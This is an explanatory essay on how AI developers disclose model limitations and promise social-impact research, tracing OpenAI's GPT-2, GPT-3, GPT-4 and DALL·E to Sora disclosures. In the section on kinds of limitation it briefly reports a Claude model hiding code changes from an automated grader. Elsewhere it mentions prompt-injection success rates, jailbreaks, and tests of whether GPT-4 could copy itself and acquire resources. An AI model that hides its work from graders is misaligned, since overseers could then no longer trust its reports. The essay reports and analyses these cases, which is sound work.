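# How AI developers describe the limits of their systems and promise to study their effects on society

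## What developers say about limits, promise to study and decide at release

Companies that build artificial intelligence usually publish a document when they release a model, the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. The document describes the model's purpose, test scores and weaknesses. An admission of weakness is a limitation statement. Some companies also make research commitments, which are promises to study a model's effects on people or society, such as its effects on jobs, fairness between groups or public life. When OpenAI announced the image generator DALL·E, for example, it promised to study jobs, bias and long-term ethics.

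These statements matter most when they come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Outsiders can use their models but can seldom see how they were built or tested, so the public record consists largely of what the companies choose to report. A company can admit a fault and leave it unfixed for years, or promise a study and never publish one. Follow-through means the actions a company took to keep its promise that outsiders can confirm from public evidence.

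### Model cards and system cards

The model card came first. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. The nine researchers, eight of them at Google, presented it at a conference in January 2019. They complained that systematic errors in commercial systems, such as face analysis that was wrong more often for darker-skinned women, came to light only after the systems were in use and the errors had harmed people.

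Their card has nine sections: basic details of the model, intended use, factors that could change its performance (skin type, lighting, the camera), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The results were to be broken down by group. Their worked example was a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. According to the card's caveats section, the test photographs had no labels for race or skin type, so the results could not show whether the program did worse on some skin types.

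Mitchell and colleagues named seven audiences, running from engineers and policymakers to the people a model affects, who might use its card to seek a remedy. That last hope looks optimistic, since *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared real cards with ethics guidelines and found that the most common transparency item was what the model can and cannot do. None of the cards discussed trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness, or explained how the model reaches its predictions.

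A model card covers one model, but the product a customer uses often includes more than that. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a combination of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose between them. A system card is a longer document that covers a model together with its safeguards, tests and remaining risks. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the finished product and cannot be judged from the model alone. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 then did much to establish the format, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026).

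System cards have grown much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counted 6 pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. A card may also be only part of what a developer publishes about a model. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro with a short model card, a separate safety report and a supplement on methods, and Samadi points out that the card's main safety claim makes sense only when read with the report. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) criticizes developers more broadly for scattering their disclosures across cards, white papers, code repositories and blog posts.

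Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that investors, governments, campaigners and researchers need different information because they make different decisions. Both have a stake in the matter, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it. But their observation seems right. A benchmark score that helps a researcher compare two models is little use to an official who wants to know how a product will affect schools. Developers have responded by publishing information at different levels of detail. Anthropic keeps a hub of plain-language summaries, and OpenAI published a short safety overview alongside the full card for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

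The developer writes all of these layers about its own system. From the outset, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that any standard format would soon prevent misleading cards, and they wanted outside audits as well.

Developers can also change a system card after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and amended it on three later dates that month. One amendment corrected health-test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted. Anyone who quotes a limitation statement therefore needs to know which version it comes from.

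### Four kinds of limitation statement

Developers use the word "limitations" for admissions that have little in common. Four kinds turn up repeatedly:

- **The system fails at a task.** Claude Sonnet 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended research tasks, Anthropic (2026) reported in its Transparency Hub.
- **The system behaves badly.** During some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide changes to code from the automated program that graded its work.
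- **The tests could not settle a question.** OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures in its tests of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.
- **A risk remains after safeguards.** OpenAI conceded that its protections for GPT-4 were limited and brittle in some cases, as Samadi recounts.

Failure and bad behaviour need different remedies. If a model cannot finish a research project, the next model may well be able to. But making a model more capable does not by itself stop it from hiding its edits from a grader, because a model that does this already has the ability it needs.

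Unsettled questions are easy to misread, because "we found no evidence of danger" sounds like good news even if the test was weak. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, it told readers to treat the results of its danger tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it released the model with the stronger protections that such an ability would require. Samadi rates this highly because the uncertainty changed the release decision, whereas many developers would only have mentioned it as a caveat.

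A test measures the risk that remains after safeguards only if the safeguards were on during the test. Anthropic reported a 7.1% chance that an attacker who hides instructions in a web page or email would succeed against Claude Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts. It tested the model without the extra protections in its products, so a customer's actual exposure could be quite different. Estimates of remaining risk are usually judgements. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm by acting in unintended ways from very low to low. It said recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, but outsiders who examine those incidents cannot recalculate the rating.

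### What makes a promise checkable

Unlike statements about a system's current limits, research commitments concern future work, and many are too vague for anyone to show that the developer has broken them. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI stated that it remains committed to improving how its models support and protect teenagers, and that it plans to share more about its monitoring "in the future". OpenAI may well do both, but neither statement gives a deadline after which a reader could say it had failed.

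Six features make a promise checkable: a named subject, a named product, a date, a responsible team, resources, and a consequence for release if the answer is bad. An invented pair of promises shows what each contributes. Suppose a developer releases a translation program called Tern. It could promise this:

> We will study how our models affect workers and society as the technology matures.

Or it could promise this:

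> By 30 June 2028, our economics team, four researchers with a budget of $2 million, will publish a study of how Tern has affected the earnings of freelance translators in Germany and Brazil. If their earnings have fallen by more than 10% relative to those of comparable freelancers, we will not add languages to Tern until we publish a plan to address the loss.

| Feature | Vague promise | Precise promise |
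|---|---|---|
| Subject | "workers and society" | earnings of freelance translators in two countries |
| Product | "our models" | Tern |
| Date | "as the technology matures" | 30 June 2028 |
| Team | "we" | the economics team |
| Resources | none stated | four researchers, $2 million |
| Consequence for release | none stated | no new languages before a published plan |

On 1 July 2028, anyone can check whether the translators study has been published. This is possible because the promise names a subject, a product and a date. Without the product, a general essay on translation and AI would satisfy it, and without the date, the developer could always say the study was still coming. The vague promise names neither a product nor a date, so almost any blog post about AI and employment, from any year, would satisfy it.

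Naming the team and resources for a promised study lets outsiders check on it while there is still time to object. If the developer names its economics team and then disbands it in 2027, a journalist can ask who is now doing the study. The journalist wouldn't know which team to ask about if the developer had said only that "we" would do it.

Only the clause about new languages makes what the developer does next depend on what the researchers find. Otherwise, the developer could publish a punctual, honest and well-funded study, learn that translators have lost a third of their income, and carry on selling Tern exactly as before, while keeping its promise in full.

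Developers have reason to leave room for new subjects in their promises, because nobody knows before release which effects will matter. A company that commits to studying only translators may miss what is happening to illustrators. But this uncertainty is not much of a reason to leave out the date of the first report or the name of the team. A precise promise can still lead to poor research, since the economists could choose a comparison group that makes the results look good. The six features show whether outsiders can hold a developer to its word, so the quality of the study has to be judged separately.

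### What a safety framework adds

Developers have already written down consequences of this sort for some dangers. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or release decisions. A full framework has three parts. A capability threshold defines a level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon. Required safeguards apply once a model reaches the threshold, such as filters that block such requests and security against theft of the model. A decision rule settles what happens if the safeguards fall short. Under the commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*|METR, a company must in the extreme case not develop or deploy the model at all.

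Sixteen companies signed at Seoul and four joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and tracks these policies. All twelve described safeguards for release. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

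Developers apply their own release rules and can rewrite them. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) explains that at OpenAI an advisory group assesses the risk left after safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and may accept that risk. METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4. A claim that a release complied with "the framework" therefore means little without a version number.

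Frameworks cover few subjects, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR's list of the threats covered by each of the twelve frameworks includes unlawful discrimination for only two companies, Cohere and NVIDIA, both among the three whose frameworks had no capability thresholds. Employment, privacy and environmental impact do not appear at all. In an account of its risk work, Anthropic explicitly separated the subjects for which it described thresholds, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous AI research, from others that it studies and assesses, including discrimination.

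The subjects developers most often leave to future research are largely ones that no threshold in their frameworks covers. A bad finding on biological weapons can trigger a rule that delays a release, but a bad finding on jobs has no set consequence unless the developer included one in its promise to study them. One defence of this omission is that frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes, and it is hard to say at what point an effect on wages becomes intolerable.

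### Five questions for every case

The cases that follow run from 2019 to 2026 and involve very different products. The same five questions apply to each:

1. **Limits admitted.** What did the developer say that the system did badly, and which of the four kinds of limitation was it?
2. **Research promised.** What did the developer undertake to study, and how many of the six features did the promise have?
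3. **Framework in force.** Which version of which safety framework applied on the day of release, if any did, and did it cover the subject at issue?
4. **Release practice.** When did the developer make the model available, to whom, with which restrictions and which documents?
5. **Follow-through.** What can an outsider show that the developer did afterwards?

A system card can help a buyer or a regulator only once it is published, so its timing is part of release practice. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, noted that some safety reports had appeared months after the models launched and others had never appeared.

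Follow-through is the hardest of the five to judge. A study that appears years later may have no connection to the original promise. If no study appears, the public has no evidence that the developer kept its promise, but the developer may have done the research without publishing it. The developer is still responsible for providing that evidence, because only it can publish what it has.

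## GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, from a withheld model to commercial release

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are language models, programs that OpenAI trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and they write by doing this repeatedly. Researchers measure their size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI released the three models between 2019 and 2023. It held back the full GPT-2 for nine months of study, opened GPT-3 to commercial users while researchers were still investigating it, and put GPT-4 on sale the day it announced the model. Newer models have overtaken all three, so their test results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's promises about them are easier to judge now that there has been time to see what followed.

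### A model in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 million web pages. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI admitted that the model repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and made mistakes about how the world works, such as describing fires that burned under water. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on highly technical subjects. OpenAI added in a footnote that it had picked the printed samples by hand.

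OpenAI worried more about GPT-2's successes than its failures. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, flood social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training data and the training code, and published a technical paper and a much smaller model instead. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit who would do so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

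OpenAI then promised, "We will further publicly discuss this strategy in six months." The promise had a subject, a product and a date, three of the six features that make a promise checkable, but no team, resources or consequence for release. It was also easy to keep, since a short blog post would have counted as public discussion. In May OpenAI promised more, saying that at the six-month mark it would publish a fuller analysis of the social implications of language models and explain how it made release decisions.

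OpenAI had no safety framework in 2019. The nearest thing was its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles in which it predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. In the Charter passage it cited, OpenAI did not specify which abilities would justify withholding a model.

The May update also called the method "staged release." OpenAI would publish the model one size at a time, from smallest to largest, and study the effects between releases.

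| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, and a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on social impacts, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a stronger detector |

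(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million.)

OpenAI published its analysis in August, within the six months it had promised. It said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. The February promise had included no such condition. OpenAI did not say how bad a finding would have to be, but it had tied a release to the results of a study, which few research commitments do.

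### What the nine months of study found

The results appeared in a report by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Nine of its fifteen authors worked at OpenAI. The company had partnered with Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested whether readers would believe news stories written by GPT-2. In their early tests, a person chose the most readable outputs, which made the model look better than it was. A follow-up removed that step. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions of the model, all from the first sentence of a single *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as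 advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each read one story. The readers rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4, and the researchers added up the ratings and rescaled them to run from 1 to 10.

The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said this small increase had made it more inclined to do so.

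This was weak support for the decision. The survey covered one news event, and Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become significant with more respondents. The full model's best stories did better than those of the next smaller version, with 19 readers giving them top marks on all three questions, against 14. OpenAI was also comparing the full model with one it had put online three months earlier. In a staged release, each stage becomes the baseline for the next, so a developer can find each step small even when the total change is large.

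The free-text answers are more worrying than the averages. Some readers noticed errors or missing sources but still trusted the story because it sounded plausible. Several suspected "fake news", but nobody said they thought a machine had written it.

Terrorism researchers at Middlebury tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 for their own use. They trained it further on four collections of texts: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. They checked the output by counting distinctive words and using a clustering program to sort the texts by topic. The adapted models quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources and wrote text that was mostly consistent with each ideology. In a small trial, an existing detector called GROVER missed most of this text. But it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, so an account would be suspicious if even one or two percent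 of its posts were flagged.

OpenAI's own work on detection also gave mixed results. Its first detector, which relied on word frequencies, was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest, in a test where guessing would score 50%. A later one reached about 95% on the largest, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose a website checked 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them written by a machine, with a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would correctly flag 950 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 4,950 written by people, so more than four in five of the posts it flagged would be false positives.

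To test GPT-2 for bias, OpenAI's researchers gave it short openings and read at least 100 completions of each. The model usually made "the criminal" a man, and it associated the word "God" mainly with Christianity. An opening in Bangla mostly produced English or gibberish. Solaiman and colleagues called these tests preliminary and noted that the field had no standard way to measure bias. They put the findings in a model card, a format that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed.

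The staff also watched online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but few explicit plans, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. OpenAI concluded from this in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not see what well-funded groups, such as state agencies, were doing in private, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The version that OpenAI feared most was also not public for nearly all of the monitoring period, so watching the forums could reveal little about what people would have done with it.

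The partner studies were incomplete when the release ended. The November report has appendices from Middlebury and Cornell, but it describes the Oregon work on bias and the Texas work on detection as still under way. OpenAI had said that its partners' research would inform the decision on the full model, but it made that decision with no results from Oregon or Texas in the report.

OpenAI's standard partnership agreement required each partner to report on its research every four weeks and to submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. Publication required OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. This rule is reasonable for research on how to misuse a model, but it also let the developer block publication by the people examining its product. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a group at Stanford University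 proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering findings without fear of losing it.

### A precaution or a publicity stunt

Critics attacked the decision from the start. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that some AI researchers considered it a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. OpenAI replied that it was running an important experiment in how to handle high-stakes research. The accusation of a stunt is hard to prove or refute, because a company can be cautious and also welcome the publicity. But a pure stunt would not have needed nine months of work, and it probably would not have ended with a report that readers believe machine-written news and that detectors are not good enough.

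A second, scientific objection was that other researchers could not check OpenAI's results without the code and training details, as *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article from the time, pointed out. The article also undercut the policy by reporting that two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, had replicated GPT-2 by August. They published their version, partly to prove that they could. A student in Munich who had planned to do the same changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model.

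Anyone with the skill and money could rebuild GPT-2 while OpenAI withheld it. OpenAI had claimed only that withholding the model would gain time. It did gain some, but honest researchers had to wait as well. By November other groups had published larger language models, so holding back the last version would no longer have protected anyone. OpenAI said that it had kept to the schedule anyway to give other developers a complete test case.

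Nine months may have been too short to answer the most important questions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a later comparison of release methods, notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Researchers can survey readers in nine months, but a study of whether machine-written text has changed an election or a profession takes longer and cannot begin until people are using the model.

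### GPT-3 and its bias tests

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 in the paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. At 175 billion parameters, the model was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. The researchers reported that it lost coherence over long passages and contradicted itself. It also struggled with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and did little better than chance on some tests of whether one sentence implies another. The researchers did not know whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in a prompt or only recognised tasks from its training.

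"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, describes a flaw in the model's testing. OpenAI's researchers had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They instead estimated the effect on each score and marked the doubtful ones with an asterisk.

The GPT-3 paper has a separate section on broader impacts, which covers misuse, bias and, briefly, energy. The researchers thought low-skilled groups posed no immediate threat of misuse, but they called people's difficulty in telling several paragraphs of GPT-3's writing from a person's a "concerning milestone". The tests for bias were much more thorough than those for GPT-2.

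For gender, the researchers gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations. They then compared the probability that it would continue with a male word, such as "man", with the probability of a female one. The male word was more likely for 83% of the occupations. Legislators, bankers and sheriffs leaned male, while nurses and receptionists leaned female. To measure the strength of the lean, they averaged a logarithm over all the jobs:

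$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{jobs}}\log\frac{P(\text{female}\mid\text{context})}{P(\text{male}\mid\text{context})}$$

A score of zero means no lean on average, and a negative score means a lean towards men. GPT-3 scored −1.11 with the neutral opening, −2.14 when the opening became "The competent detective was a", and −1.15 with "incompetent" instead. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual in the field, a male word was on average about three times as likely as a female one in the neutral version and about eight and a half times as likely in the "competent" version.

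The researchers had GPT-3 and six smaller versions complete sentences about people of different races, 800 times per prompt, and scored the accompanying words as positive or negative. "Asian" ranked highest in three of the seven models and "Black" ranked lowest in five. The gaps were slightly smaller in the larger models. They warned that their prompts had pushed the models to talk about race, and that a passage about slavery would score as negative whatever its point of view. In a similar test on religion, the words "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared with Islam more often than with the other religions.

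These tests measure associations in text. They showed that GPT-3 had absorbed stereotypes, but not how job applicants would fare if a company used it to sort applications. The researchers knew they had only made a start, and said they expected bias to be an area of "continuous research" for them. They described no specific studies and, unlike in the promise about GPT-2, set no date on which anyone could ask for the results.

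The broader-impacts section does not mention employment. The subject came up five months later, when researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss open questions about GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) lists automation's effect on the labour market among the topics, along with disinformation and the difficulty of reducing bias.

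### Study and sale in parallel

OpenAI let businesses use GPT-3 while scholars were still testing it for bias. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that the company knew the model was biased and still gave a limited group of vetted developers and firms access for commercial use. In 2021 the Vox reporter had asked Sandhini Agarwal, a researcher on OpenAI's policy team, whether it made sense to do both at once. She agreed that "so far, our strategy has been to have it happen in parallel", and added that this should perhaps change for future models.

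There is a decent case for releasing a model while still studying its effects. OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own computers and could cut off a customer who abused it, but it could not take back GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. Customers also do things that researchers don't predict in the laboratory. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, made this argument about a later model, telling Vox that "it's valuable to get in contact with reality".

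But the argument supports a small trial better than commercial use, because once a business has built a product on a model, a bad result from the researchers costs somebody money. OpenAI had said in 2019 that a partner's findings might stop the release of GPT-2. The GPT-3 paper contains no such condition, so its readers could not know what level of bias, if any, would have led the company to restrict access. OpenAI was more cautious in 2022 with the image generator DALL·E 2. According to Vox, it first opened the system to only about 400 people, for non-commercial use, after outside testers advised a limited release.

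### GPT-4 and the details OpenAI kept back

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT Plus subscribers got access under a usage cap. Software developers could join a waiting list, and OpenAI sent the first invitations the same day. The company published a technical report and a long system card with the model. Fortune (2023) quoted OpenAI's admission that the model was "still flawed, still limited".

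GPT-4's main flaw was that it still invented facts, which researchers call hallucination. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on internal tests designed to induce errors. In the launch post, OpenAI described the gain as "40% higher". Both figures can be right if the second is a relative gain, which would mean the score rose from roughly 48% to 67%. Those two scores would have told a customer more about how often GPT-4 got things wrong than the size of the improvement did, but the customer would have had to calculate them or estimate them from a chart.

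A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions after its first phase of training. Its calibration became significantly worse after OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In the version sold to customers, confidence was therefore a less reliable guide to whether an answer was correct. OpenAI also warned in the *GPT-4 System Card* that the model's mistakes were more convincing than those of earlier models, because it wrote with authority and in detail. Users would therefore feel less need to check its answers, even though they had more reason to do so.

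OpenAI also listed other limits without giving figures for them. GPT-4 had little information about events after September 2021, accepted obviously false statements from users, and put security holes into the code it wrote. Safety training made it 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests, but users could still get around that training with prompts known as jailbreaks.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 commercially in 2023, it said more about risk than it had for either earlier model but far less about the model itself. The technical report doesn't give the model's size, the hardware or amount of computation used, how the training data was assembled or, beyond a general outline, how the model was trained. OpenAI gave two reasons, the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. In 2019 it had kept GPT-2 back but described it openly, and even listed the thousand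 websites that supplied the most training text.

The safety reason is serious, since technical details could help a careless rival. But OpenAI also gave a commercial reason, and outsiders cannot tell how much each counted. Secrecy also made some research on social effects harder. For example, researchers could start estimating the energy used to train GPT-3 from the computation figure in its paper, but the GPT-4 report gave no such figure. OpenAI said it planned to share more technical details with "additional third parties" who could advise it on this trade-off, but it did not name them or give a date.

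### What OpenAI said it would soon publish

OpenAI made several promises of research on society in the GPT-4 documents, each worded differently. At the end of the technical report's section on risks, it wrote that it would "soon publish" recommendations for how society could prepare for AI and "initial ideas for projecting AI's possible economic impacts". In a footnote, it promised "additional thoughts" on social and economic implications, including the need for regulation. In the launch post, it said only that it would soon share more of its thinking.

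The first version is the best of the three because OpenAI commits to producing two specific things, a set of recommendations and a method for estimating economic effects. But in it OpenAI gives no date beyond "soon" and does not mention a team, resources or any consequence for the model, which was already on sale.

In the system card, OpenAI also said it expected GPT-4 to affect even jobs that require years of training, such as legal work, and warned that it might displace workers, lower wages and increase inequality. It said it was investing in efforts to monitor these effects through experiments on how workers perform with the model, surveys of users and firms, and a programme that gives researchers access. This commitment is more precise about methods than most such promises, but again it has no deadline. On the card's closing page, OpenAI called for more research on economic and social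 resilience and referred readers to its existing work on the labour market.

A study that fits the promise appeared the same month. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) examined which American jobs language models could affect. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI. They wrote a rubric for judging how well the tasks in an occupation match what language models can do, which human experts and GPT-4 then applied to occupations across the economy. The researchers estimated that about 80% of American workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected. They also concluded that language models look like a general-purpose technology (also abbreviated GPT), the economists' term for inventions such as electricity that spread through the whole economy.

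The estimate of affected tasks does not show what would happen to workers' jobs or pay. A paralegal who drafts letters twice as fast might earn more, earn less or be out of work. "GPTs are GPTs" also does not predict when firms would adopt the technology. Some of its evidence about what language models can do came from GPT-4, which was one of the raters.

Even so, the paper is a good match for the promised "initial ideas for projecting" economic effects. Its abstract does not mention the promise, so the evidence for the link is the paper's date, subject and authorship. Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin, who co-wrote the paper, had led evaluations for GPT-4, and the technical report credits Mishkin for economic impact. The paper appeared so soon after the promise that OpenAI was probably announcing work it had nearly finished. That is a sensible way to make a promise, but it is little evidence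 of whether the company would start a study because it had promised one.

The recommendations for society are harder to trace. No publication matches them as clearly as *GPTs are GPTs* matches the economic half, but the promise is so loosely worded that OpenAI could cite almost any later essay or testimony on AI policy as fulfilling it. The monitoring of workers is about as hard to trace. OpenAI's economic research since 2025 bears on the subject, but two or more years later is not "soon". The research can't be called late either, because the system card set no deadline.

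### Which studies came before release

Over these four years OpenAI continued to study its models before releasing them. It spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4 and had more than 50 outside experts try to make the model misbehave. Agarwal, who had told Vox that OpenAI studied its models and sold them at the same time, helped to lead the work on GPT-4's system card. The tests OpenAI completed before the launch mostly covered dangerous abilities and harmful answers, and research on jobs and wages came afterwards.

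OpenAI began selling GPT-4 before tests for dangerous abilities were complete. The Alignment Research Center, an independent group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money or other resources. It found the model ineffective at this, but it had tested earlier versions than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the group would need to test the final version, and adapt it through further training, "before a reliable judgement" was possible.

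OpenAI had also asked expert forecasters how the launch might affect the race between AI companies, which it feared would lower safety standards. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would slow the race. OpenAI does not report in the card that it acted on this prediction or explain why it did not.

Part of the change is excusable, because nobody can measure what a model does to wages before people use it, so research on employment has to overlap with release to some extent. GPT-2 was also a research project with no paying customers, so OpenAI lost little by waiting. But a company can still decide in advance which findings would make it slow down. OpenAI did this loosely in August 2019, when it said that a partner's results could change its plans for the full GPT-2. It attached no such condition to its research on GPT-4 and jobs, so it could have kept selling the model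 whatever the economists found.

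## DALL·E to Sora 2, a promise to study jobs, bias and long-term ethics

OpenAI announced DALL·E, a program that makes pictures from written captions, on 5 January 2021. It was a version of GPT-3 with 12 billion parameters, trained on captions paired with images. It could often fill in details that a caption left out, such as the shadow of a capybara sitting in a field at sunrise.

OpenAI admitted in its announcement, *DALL·E* (2021), that the model struggled with captions that described several things at once. To draw a hedgehog in a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green trousers, for example, it had to match each colour to the right garment. As OpenAI added objects, DALL·E mixed up their colours and its success rate fell sharply. Rewording a caption could also make it fail, even if the meaning stayed the same. When evaluators compared the model with its successor, they preferred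 DALL·E 2 for matching the caption 71.7% of the time, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*.

OpenAI also said in the 2021 post that it planned to analyse the economic impact of models like DALL·E on "certain work processes and professions", the potential for bias in their output, and the longer-term ethical challenges of the technology.

This promise has at most two of the six features that make a promise checkable. It names its subjects, although "certain professions" could mean illustrators or almost any other workers, and it loosely names a product ("models like DALL·E"). It specifies no team, resources or consequence for release, and no date, unlike OpenAI's six-month promise about GPT-2. But it covers employment, which the GPT-3 paper's section on broader impacts had left out.

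### Where the three subjects turn up

OpenAI has published risk documents with its later image and video systems. The one for DALL·E 2, from April 2022, was titled "Risks and Limitations", and OpenAI later cited it as a system card. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) covers an image generator that worked inside ChatGPT, and the *Sora System Card* (2024) covers a program that made videos of up to 20 seconds. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published in March, covers an image generator built into one of ChatGPT's language models. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) covers a video model that also produced sound, and the social app that OpenAI launched with it. OpenAI has since issued at least two more image cards, the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) in September.

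In the table, "measured" means OpenAI published a test and its result. "Long-term ethics" covers any discussion of effects beyond the misuse of a particular picture or video.

| Document | Jobs | Bias | Long-term ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2, April 2022 | Mentioned: "Economic" is one of the listed risks | Mentioned: findings that OpenAI called preliminary | Mentioned: public trust in images, a race to invest |
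| DALL·E 3, October 2023 | Absent | Measured: score for varied descriptions of people rose from 60.8 to 64.0 | Mentioned: beauty ideals, human values |
| Sora, December 2024 | Absent, though artists commented on the product | Mentioned: a promise to reduce it, no test | Absent, apart from a heading |
| GPT-4o images, March 2025 | Absent | Measured: 79% of single-person images showed men, against 86% for DALL·E 3 | Absent |
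| Sora 2, September 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### Bias, the subject OpenAI studied most

OpenAI said it was in the early stages of examining bias in DALL·E 2, according to Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*.

OpenAI then reported that one of its own safeguards, filtering explicit images out of the training data, had made the problem worse. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explained that, for the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data drew more men than women, but one trained on the filtered data drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI suspected that the filter removed more images of women because the original data more often showed them in sexualised contexts. It adjusted its training method to counter this. For DALL·E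 3 it relaxed some broad filters and added narrower ones, partly to reduce the same bias. This is the sort of study the 2021 promise seemed to describe, because OpenAI found an effect it did not want and changed the product.

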